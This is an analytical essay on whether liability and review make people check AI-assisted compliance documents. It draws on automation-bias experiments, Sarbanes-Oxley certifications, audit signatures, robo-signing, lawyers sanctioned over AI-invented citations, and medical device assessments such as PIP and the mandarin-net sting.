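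| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the tool's good record from that of receiving any suggestion. Biro and colleagues also suspected that a run of accurate drafts had made the doctors in their study less watchful, though they did not test this.

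*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research and reports that explanations can make people rely too much on a machine's advice, but reduce this overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from an accuracy figure to the test log makes the figure easy to check, while a fluent paragraph on why the figure is acceptable adds reasons to accept it without giving the reader anything to compare it to. The same summary reports that people rely less on the machine if they must decide before they see its recommendation. For instance, a reviewer who lists the risks they expect a hiring tool to pose before opening the generated risk section would be more likely to notice one that is missing.

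Good records help AI auditors as well as people. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors 50 claims from a research report, 25 of which they had falsified. The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Without the research records, its score fell to 0.268. Scattered records also caused problems in a test on another system, whose evidence was spread across separate experiments. All three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about its test data.

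Telling reviewers that a machine wrote something may do little to make them check it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four short files of human-written code into which the researchers had injected faults. Some sections were labelled as the work of an AI tool, and the researchers used eye tracking to record where the developers looked. As the title indicates, the developers spent longer on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more closely.

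The best evidence on the other side is that people do better at work they know and care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and in the few studies where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. That seems right but is incomplete, because the doctors and the radiologists were experts doing familiar work and still missed a great deal.

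None of these experiments varied how much time or how many documents the reviewers had. Biro and colleagues listed workload among the possible reasons for the missed errors, and the research on patent examiners that Naito cites also suggests that workload matters. No one has shown that fluent prose itself makes experts miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

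### Skipped reviews and fines

Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information and advice, surveyed 273 senior decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40% of the compliance teams in the survey always or often act on AI-generated guidance about regulations without expert review. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the others. According to *Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks* (Catugal, 2026), 7% of the teams that rarely or never skip review reported a fine, compared with 27% of all the rest.

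The headlines suggest that skipping the review led to the fines, but the survey cannot show this. Suppose that review makes no difference at all, and that 40% of companies that use AI heavily get fined, compared with 10% of light users, because heavy users have more products, more filings and more regulators. Suppose also that heavy users make up 90% of the teams that skip review and 10% of the teams that don't. The skippers' fine rate would then be

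0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

and the other teams' rate would be

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

These invented figures reproduce Enhesa's gap exactly, even though review contributes nothing to it. The survey results suggest that something similar may be happening. Of the teams that had put sensitive material into personal AI tools, 82% reported a negative outcome from AI, compared with 9% of the teams that had not. It is more likely that the first group also uses AI more, or is careless in other ways, than that typing a trade secret into a chatbot leads to an incorrect filing.

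The wording may also create part of the gap. Catugal lists fines among the consequences of "unverified or incorrect AI output". A team that checks everything has no unverified output to blame, so it may report fewer such fines even if regulators penalise it as often. Respondents also reported their own habits and fines, without records to confirm either, and Enhesa has an interest in the answer because it sells expert advice. The 40% is probably the most useful figure, since managers have little reason to exaggerate how often their teams act on unreviewed guidance.

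### From a short message to a technical file

No study appears to have planted errors in a technical file under the AI Act, or a comparable conformity file, and counted how many the company's reviewers found. Any estimate for such files therefore has to come from studies of other kinds of documents.

The four errors in the doctors' drafts have rough counterparts in the technical file for a hiring tool. A misspelt medicine resembles a wrong version number, and outdated vaccination advice resembles an accuracy figure from before the last retraining. A program could catch both by comparing the file with current records. The missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis are more like a serious risk that the file never mentions. Only five of the 20 doctors dealt with the ketoacidosis, although they had the patient's message describing the symptoms. Someone reviewing a technical file may have no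 comparable source to check it against.

Errors are probably harder to find in longer documents, because two contradictory statements may be forty pages apart. More time should help reviewers find errors, but only if they use it for checking. The experiments allowed minutes or an hour, while a compliance team can spend days on a file, rerun a test or call the engineer.

A team also has several readers. If each misses two thirds of the errors, and they miss them independently of one another, three readers together miss

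(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

and five miss about 13%. Real readers tend to overlook the same things. Suppose instead that half of the errors are invisible to anyone who has only the file, and that each reader catches two thirds of the rest. A single reader still misses two thirds overall, but three readers now miss 52%, and adding more readers can never bring the figure below 50%.

Adding more AI reviewers helps little if they make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families shared so many errors that their votes counted for only about two independent ones. Teams of humans and AI look more promising. In another study the paper cites, AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they complemented the human reviewers.

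The most valuable extra reader of a technical file is someone with different information. A second compliance officer reading the same pages may well miss that nobody tested a particular age group, but the engineer who ran the tests would probably already know.

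## Whether liability makes signatories check: financial reporting and the courts

An engineer who knows about a gap in the testing can help a signatory only if the signatory asks. Defenders of the signature expect the fear of punishment to make signatories ask, and American financial law relies heavily on that expectation. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally answerable for the reports the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator.

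### What executives certify

Section 302 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires both officers to certify in every annual and quarterly report that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission;
- as far as they know, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results;
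- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that other staff pass material information up to them, and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them;
- they have reported whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

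A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The declaration under the AI Act contains nothing comparable.

The duty to design controls removes much of the protection that the phrase "as far as they know" might otherwise give an officer who knows very little. An executive who never set up a way for problems to be reported to senior management has made a false statement about the controls, even if the accounts are correct.

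Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The officers sign a second statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Anyone who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply risks a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison. For wilful offences, the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets the maximum at $5 million and 20 years.

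Prosecutors must therefore prove what the signatory knew, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to the fraud and testified against him, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but only if the person suspected the truth and took steps not to confirm it. This rule may not cover an executive who signs without asking questions.

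Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay bonuses and profits from selling company shares received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out. The U.S. Code does not specify whose misconduct counts, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it need not be the officer's own. Officers must repay even if they did not know about the misconduct, so section 304 gives them a stronger reason to check than section 906 does, although the penalty is milder.

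### Passing the task down

No finance chief can personally check the accounts of forty subsidiaries, so many companies use sub-certifications, in which division managers sign statements about their own figures before the top officers sign for the whole company. The Act does not require them. They can give an executive real knowledge, because a warehouse manager is better placed to know whether the stock exists. They can also serve mainly to protect the executive, who can point to the managers' signatures if something goes wrong.

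The chain is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of forty managers has a 98% chance of signing a correct statement, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all forty statements are correct is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

The finance chief can improve the odds by asking why a figure moved or visiting a warehouse, but not by collecting the forty signatures. A provider could use the same arrangement for a technical file, with the data team signing for the data and the testers for the test results. AESIA's pilot companies already assign parts of the file to named people.

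Studies of the certifications themselves have had mixed results. In 2002, shortly before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no effect on share prices. Investors may have thought the oaths worthless, or already known which companies to trust. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies reported more cautiously once the certifications began, and recognised losses sooner than gains.

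Lobo and Zhou's result fits the idea that executives became more careful. But the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and introduced audits of internal controls, and people in finance had just seen Enron collapse. We cannot tell how much the signature contributed by comparing the years before and after the Act.

### Signing a report and being named on a form

Research on auditors has come closer to isolating the effect of the signature. British audit partners, the accountants who lead audits on behalf of their firms, have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of the rule. Abnormal accruals, which are unexplained accounting adjustments that managers can use to move profits from one year to another, fell. Fewer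 companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors qualified more of their reports, formally stating a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), suggested a similar rule in 2009. It argued that signing would have a psychological effect, as it expected the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications to have. The audit firms replied that partners already felt accountable and that the rule would raise legal risks and costs. After six years of argument, the board compromised. Since 31 January 2017, the partner has signed only the firm's name on the report, and the firm has disclosed the partner's name on a separate form on the board's website, up to 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing.

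Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, tested the compromise. Li had also worked on the British study. A simple comparison with the year before seemed to show an effect, because discretionary accruals fell and fees rose. The researchers then compared the change with what happened at companies the rule did not affect:

effect of the rule = (change at affected companies) − (change at unaffected companies)

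If suspicious adjustments fall by two points in both groups, the estimated effect of the rule is zero. One comparison group consisted of large companies that had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and published a recording or transcript. The other consisted of companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect.

Most of the apparent effect then disappeared. Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news sooner. Fees rose by about 4% against the first comparison group but not against the second. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large an effect they could have missed. For discretionary accruals in the first comparison, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The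 British estimate was a fall of 0.041, so any American improvement on this measure was probably less than half as large.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. One is that signing your own name affects you more than being named on a form that somebody files a month later. The other is that a little more exposure made no difference to American partners, who already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than British ones. A Dutch study by Blay and colleagues counts against the first, because partners in the Netherlands also had to sign their own names and audit quality did not change noticeably. The researchers in all these studies inferred audit quality from the accounts and did not observe whether partners read more of the working papers.

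The evidence is rather discouraging for signatories of technical files. Annex V of the AI Act already requires a name on a public document, but printing one has coincided with better work in some cases and not in others. The British partners were also experts who had led the work they signed for, unlike many signatories of declarations.

### Ten thousand signatures a month

An affidavit puts the signatory under a stricter duty than a declaration of conformity, because it is sworn, and knowingly lying in it is perjury. After the American housing crash, banks and loan servicers needed huge numbers of affidavits to repossess homes. Each one stated that the signatory had personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. In 2010 an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he had been signing about 10,000 documents a month without reading them through. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, that is about one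 minute per document.

The practice, soon known as robo-signing, came to light because a homeowner in Maine contested her repossession. A retired bank lawyer volunteering for her questioned the GMAC employee under oath. Each affidavit looked normal, so judges might otherwise have accepted thousands more. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large servicers soon paused repossessions too.

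Federal banking regulators then examined about 2,800 repossession files at 14 servicers. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, published in 2011, found serious weaknesses in how servicers prepared and signed affidavits, but the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments. Most of the unread statements about default were therefore probably true. Signing them unread was still wrong, because the courts had relied on someone having checked, and a borrower whose bank had made a mistake lost that protection. The findings show that a company can sign without checking for years with few visible errors, which gives its managers little reason to stop.

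In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, mostly in relief for borrowers. The founder of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for servicers, went to prison for five years. Her staff had signed other people's names on more than a million documents. The threat of a perjury charge had not stopped any of this. Managers set the workload of the employees who signed in bulk but did not swear the oath themselves.

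### An auditor that copied its own files

Benjamin Borgers controlled his own workload as the owner of the audit firm BF Borgers. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) describes him as the firm's only audit partner. According to the SEC (2024), more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023 incorporated the firm's audits and reviews. That is about 50 a month, or more than two every working day.

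Auditors' working papers record what they checked and who reviewed it. The SEC found that, on Borgers's instructions, staff had copied papers from earlier jobs, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers described planning meetings that never took place, and approvals by Borgers and by a second reviewer who had not reviewed the work. One employee used several usernames to sign off papers within seconds, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of the case, *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024).

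The firm had 369 clients with affected filings, and at least three quarters of the filings relied on work that violated auditing standards. In May 2024 the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC. Together the penalties come to roughly $9,300 per filing. Clients had to find a new auditor immediately, and many had to pay to have past years audited again.

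Personal exposure did not prevent the fraud. The 2017 rule required the firm to name its partner for every annual audit, so Borgers's name should have appeared on the board's website hundreds of times. Anyone who counted the entries could have wondered how one person led so many audits. The SEC credits its own staff with the investigation but does not explain in its announcement what first made them suspicious. Clients had little reason to complain, because they were getting the signed reports they needed.

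An inspector who compared the copied papers from one year to the next would have seen the same sentences with different dates. A language model could describe an imaginary planning meeting in new words for each client, so the same fraud would now leave fewer traces in the text. Inspectors would have to check other evidence, such as calendars, login times and whether the client remembers the meeting.

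Regulators have begun to consider how auditors themselves use AI. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reported that the six largest firms had no formal way to monitor how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. The firms could show only that they had approved a tool before using it. In the United States, amended PCAOB standards on technology-assisted analysis now apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They set out what auditors must do to establish that the electronic information they analyse is reliable. In both countries the partner remains responsible for the audit.

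### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

American lawyers have an unusually direct personal duty to check what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Opposing lawyers can also easily find out whether a cited case exists, and they have every reason to look. If liability makes signatories check documents in any setting, it should do so in this one.

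In the first famous failure, Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly by consciously avoiding the truth. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers, but later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the downloadable version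 and found that people without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Most of these lawyers were treated fairly leniently. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. Sums of money are recorded in 158, with a median of $3,000, though some are the other side's legal costs rather than fines. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. The lawyers there deleted the fake citations but left in the legal claims those citations had supported, which the judge called a cover-up.

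Recent orders vary a good deal. A New York lawyer lost the case as a sanction and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Massachusetts judge barred a California lawyer from a case after three faulty filings and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

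The median sum is low enough to leave a busy lawyer with a weak financial motive. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes an hour worth $300. Suppose also that checking prevents an invented case in one brief out of five, and that courts catch half of those that slip through. If every lawyer caught paid $3,000, the expected saving would be

20% × 50% × $3,000 = $300

which only just covers the hour. Since a sum appears in only about 27% of the lawyers' cases, the expected saving is nearer $80. The median understates the average, because a few awards are very large, and it leaves out lost clients, suspension and public embarrassment. Those are probably what most lawyers fear.

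### A count without a denominator

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists 2,184 cases, but it includes only those a court has addressed, so the total cannot show that the threat of sanctions has failed. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, or how many fakes went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about the cases on legal research platforms, which show only the lawyers who were caught and whose courts then reported it.

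The number of cases in a year is roughly

cases = A × e × d

where A is the number of filings prepared with AI, e the share that still contain an invented citation when the lawyer files them, and d the share of those that end up in a published decision. Deterrence should lower e. But A has certainly grown, and d has probably grown too, since judges and opponents now know what to look for.

At the pace of the first nine months, American lawyers' cases in 2026 would come to about 2.25 times the number in 2025. Very different changes in lawyers' behaviour are compatible with that increase:

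| Filings prepared with AI | Share of errors that courts catch and report | What must have happened to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | It more than doubled |
| Doubled | Unchanged | It rose by about an eighth |
| Tripled | Unchanged | It fell by a quarter |
| Tripled | Rose by half | It halved |

So sanctions may be working well, or hardly at all. We can't tell by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves either, because we don't know how many AI-assisted filings each group made. A court could find out by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings each year, which would measure e directly, whether or not an opponent had complained.

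The cases show that a strict duty to inquire has not been enough to make every lawyer look up citations, which takes minutes. Judges also, understandably, reward candour. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that a more forthcoming response would probably have reduced the sanction. A Colorado lawyer who noticed fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. Lawyers may learn from these orders to apologise quickly rather than to check citations before filing.

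A Delaware case is closer to the signatory's own position. Three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but the judge fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing him seems fair, but if late delivery regularly reduces the penalty, a signatory has less reason to insist on seeing the document early.

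Some courts have tried to make the signature more specific. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that whoever signs a filing must verify that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. Florida's rule names two things the lawyer must have checked, which makes it harder to sign without thinking of either, but the rule is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

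### Accountable for what

Experiments can supply the comparison that the court cases lack, because the researcher decides who is accountable and counts every error. The experiments closest to the signatory's problem come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulation in which students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map while a computer aid gave them instructions. The students knew that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges never did. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average the students obeyed 3.92 of these, and only one student obeyed none.

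The aid also failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Yet across all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 89 correct responses to 84. The experiment supports both the defenders' case and the sceptics' case, since the aid improved the overall result but made people worse at noticing its failures.

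In *Accountability and automation bias*, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability would help. They told some students that they would be held accountable afterwards, and varied what they were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task brought no such improvement. A compliance officer whose manager asks only whether the file went out on time is wrongly held accountable for speed instead of accuracy, even if the law holds the company responsible for the file's accuracy.

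Professionals may respond less to this kind of pressure. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots a comparable test and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards rather than producing it experimentally, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Airline pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own, so an experimenter can add little pressure. The same reasoning might explain why American audit partners hardly reacted to being named.

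A cheaper idea was to have people sign a form before filling it in. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest when they did this. One of their experiments used mileage reports from about 13,000 car insurance policies. Governments and insurers took an interest because the change costs nothing. But when the same researchers and two colleagues repeated the work with larger samples, they found no effect, which they reported in 2020 in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. A year later, other researchers showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

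A provider therefore has no good reason to expect that putting the signature box at the top of the page will make declarations more honest. The original idea also concerned deliberate lying. Most people who sign a generated file without reading it are not knowingly lying, so a reminder to be honest might not help here even if it did reduce deliberate lying.

### When a penalty leads to checking

These cases differ most in whether an outsider had a reason to check. Opposing lawyers look up citations because a fake one helps them win, and the Maine homeowner's lawyer questioned the GMAC employee because the client's house was at stake. BF Borgers's clients wanted their reports, and the firm carried on for at least two and a half years. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool is closer to BF Borgers's position. An authority may never request the file, and employers who have bought the tool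 don't want to learn that it is unlawful. A rejected applicant who sues has a reason to check the file, but would first have to obtain it.

Even a well-informed opponent cannot make a signatory check if the signatory lacks the time or authority to do so. Heavier penalties for the GMAC employee would probably have led to resignations, or to someone else signing at the same speed. Penalties on the managers who set the monthly volume would have been more useful. Section 302 similarly makes top executives responsible for the controls as well as the figures, and a provider could do the same by having the director who sets the review budget sign the declaration.

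The rule also has to penalise failing to check, not just knowing that the file was false. Section 906 does not cover a signatory who merely failed to check, but section 304, Rule 11 and the drug rule under which the FDA cited Purolea do. Liability is most likely to change what signatories do when it covers unchecked statements, when an outsider is likely to find the errors, and when the person at risk can delay signing until somebody has done the work. The AI Act's fines could meet the first condition if authorities read Annex VI as requiring a real examination. For self-assessed products, the second condition is the hardest to meet, and a higher maximum fine would do little to make outsiders more likely to find errors.

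## Medical devices: what outside assessors caught and what they missed

If outsiders are unlikely to check a self-assessed file, an obvious remedy is to require an outside assessor to examine it before the product goes on sale. All but the least risky medical devices have been subject to this kind of review for decades. Their history shows how much an outside assessor adds to the maker's own signature, and which false statements both the signer and the assessor miss.

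### Two routes to market

In the European Union, the maker of a higher-risk device, such as a hip implant, chooses a notified body and pays its fees. The body's assessors examine the technical file and audit the company's quality management system on site, but they know most test results only from reports. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate, and the maker signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The assessors have a commercial reason to be accommodating, because a client who expects a refusal can go to a competitor.

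In the United States, most medium-risk devices that need clearance go through a process called 510(k). The maker compares its device with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. The agency normally does this without testing the device or inspecting the factory, so it depends on the documents even more than a notified body does. Some makers first send their files to an outside review organisation. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Issues Cautionary Reminder to Medical Device Manufacturers*, the agency planned to stop routinely repeating those reviews. High-risk devices go through a stricter procedure, which usually requires clinical evidence.

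The American signatory asserts more than the European one. A 510(k) must include a signed statement that, to the best of the submitter's knowledge, all the data are truthful and accurate and no material fact is missing. But a signatory who sees no reason to doubt a laboratory's report can sign honestly even if the laboratory made up the results.

Comparison with a predicate can also carry a fault from one device to the next. *Regulation of Implantable Medical Devices*, by the Women's Health Council, a New Zealand advocacy group, gives the example of ProteGen, a surgical mesh recalled after causing severe injuries. By then the FDA had cleared several other meshes by comparison with it, and the recall did not prompt the agency to review those decisions. The files for the later meshes could have described their resemblance to ProteGen accurately even if the meshes shared its fault.

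### An accurate-looking file for a different implant

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Its file described medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled most of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the file and audited the quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

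Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Its auditors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had neither examined the business records nor ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

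TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and the industry takes the same view. In Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Polémique sur les DM*, a director of SNITEM, the French device makers' association, said PIP had set up a system to hide its practices from the notified body.

PIP's file described an acceptable implant, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed the fraud. The assessors needed evidence that PIP had not written itself. If a company buys three tonnes of medical gel and puts 300 grams into each implant, it has enough for 10,000 implants. If it has sold 80,000, the other 70,000 contain something else. An auditor with the invoices could work this out in a minute without knowing anything about silicone.

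### The mandarin net

PIP's file hid the danger. The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten tested what assessors do when a file states the danger openly. Schouten, a reporter for the television programme *Radar*, had heard from dozens of women injured by vaginal mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs. *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), gives her account of the test. Her team bought a bag of mandarins, cut up the net, photographed it and went to notified bodies with a hidden camera, posing as a company that wanted to sell the net as a mesh.

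Columbia Journalism Review's *Under the skin of ICIJ’s Implant Files* (2018) describes how the team prepared the dossier, working with an Oxford professor and copying much of the text from the internet. They argued that the net resembled meshes already on sale, but all the devices they cited had known safety problems and one was not a vaginal mesh. They also wrote that about one woman in three would suffer serious, permanent injury. Schouten haggled over the price and told each notified body that a competitor had offered a better one.

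Three notified bodies reviewed the dossier and none raised a safety concern, according to ICIJ (2019). Schouten said they had pointed out only easily fixed faults, such as missing translations. The Wisbech Standard, a British local newspaper, reported that the footage showed officials at TÜV Austria, one of the three, saying they could foresee "no problem" with a CE mark.

TÜV Austria gave a different account in its *Correction regarding "Radar" television broadcasts* (2014), sent nine days after the first broadcast. The company said it had raised 14 important objections, none of which the programme had mentioned. It said it had asked about sterility and the material's compatibility with the body, and had noted that the whole risk management dossier was missing. It denied that the net could have received a CE mark.

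| Question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Did the notified bodies review the dossier? | Three did. |
| Did they question the injury rate? | None did, according to Schouten. |
| Did they find other faults? | Yes. Schouten recalls minor ones, while TÜV Austria lists 14 that it calls important. |
| Did officials expect the net to succeed? | TÜV Austria's officials said so on camera. |
| Did anyone inspect the factory? | No, because there was no factory. |
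| Did anyone issue a certificate? | No. The application stopped before that stage. |

Europe therefore did not approve a mandarin net, although people often claim it did. A SNITEM director told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that the net would not have survived the first five minutes of the first audit. That seems likely, because the auditors would have tried to visit the factory and found that there wasn't one. But a real company with a clean factory and an equally dangerous mesh would have passed that check, and stopping the mesh would then have depended on somebody objecting to the injury rate.

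TÜV Austria's list included sterility and a missing risk analysis, which are safety matters, so it is also hard to accept that none of the assessors raised a safety concern. TÜV Austria's staff could evidently spot what was missing from a dossier, but they may have been slower to react to an alarming sentence in it, or may not have read closely before the client had signed a contract. *Radar* also used hidden-camera footage of BSI, another notified body, but that came from a training course. In its reply, published as Radar's *Reactie*, BSI complained that the programme had cut three days of teaching to under three minutes.

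In an earlier, similar test in 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a metal hip modelled on a recalled one and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the hip passed as an acceptable design even though its dossier stated that it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. The reporters had asked the bodies for quotations, so the test did not produce 14 full assessments and does not give a failure rate.

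Real meshes provide better evidence than fake ones because notified bodies had certified them. A Dutch government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reports shortcomings in the files of several pelvic meshes that had valid certificates at the time. Notified bodies suspended the certificates of the meshes inserted through the vagina and restored them in 2020. The makers of meshes inserted through the abdomen corrected different shortcomings without losing their certificates. The government stressed that a faulty file does not necessarily mean an unsafe mesh.

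### Guinea pigs with identical weights

The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warned that a growing number of laboratories that test devices for manufacturers were sending their clients data that were fabricated or copied from other submissions. Many of these laboratories were in China and India. By June 2026, the FDA had announced that it would reject all data from three Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link, SDWH and CCIC Huatongwei, until they had addressed its concerns, according to its *Notifications on Data Integrity*.

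The laboratories tested whether materials harm living tissue. In one test, staff implant samples in rabbits' muscles and a pathologist scores the tissue under a microscope. In another, staff treat guinea pigs with an extract of the material, look for an allergic reaction, and weigh the animals before and after. The FDA (2025) told Mid-Link that its reports contained identical sets of starting weights for different groups of guinea pigs on different dates. MedTech Dive reported that inspectors also found several animals that had gained exactly the same amount of weight.

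One match proves very little. Suppose a laboratory records starting weights between 300.0 and 330.0 grams to a tenth of a gram, which gives 301 possible values, and that weight gains are spread evenly over 201 values. The chance that two particular animals match on both figures is

1 ÷ (301 × 201) ≈ 1 in 60,500

But 1,000 animals form almost 500,000 pairs, so about eight pairs would match by chance. The chance that ten animals in one study would match ten in another, in the same order, is less than one in 10⁴⁷. Real weights cluster around the average, which makes coincidences more common than these estimates, but not nearly common enough to explain whole groups of matches.

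The letter that the FDA (2026) sent to CCIC Huatongwei on 12 June lists many more anomalies. A device maker holding its own report could have noticed some of them, but the agency could notice others only because it receives reports from many makers:

| Anomaly | Could one client have seen it? |
|---|---|
| Pairs of guinea pig weights that also appear in other reports | No |
| Identical tissue scores in rabbit studies of different device parts | Only a client that had ordered several of the studies |
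| Identical handwritten records in different studies | Only with the raw records from several studies |
| Guinea pigs that gained weight in almost a straight line | Yes |
| Average weight gains 36% to 68% below normal, with no comment | Yes, with some knowledge of guinea pigs |
| No bleeding or tissue reaction in 84 rabbits with 560 implant sites | Partly, since each of the seven studies used 12 rabbits |

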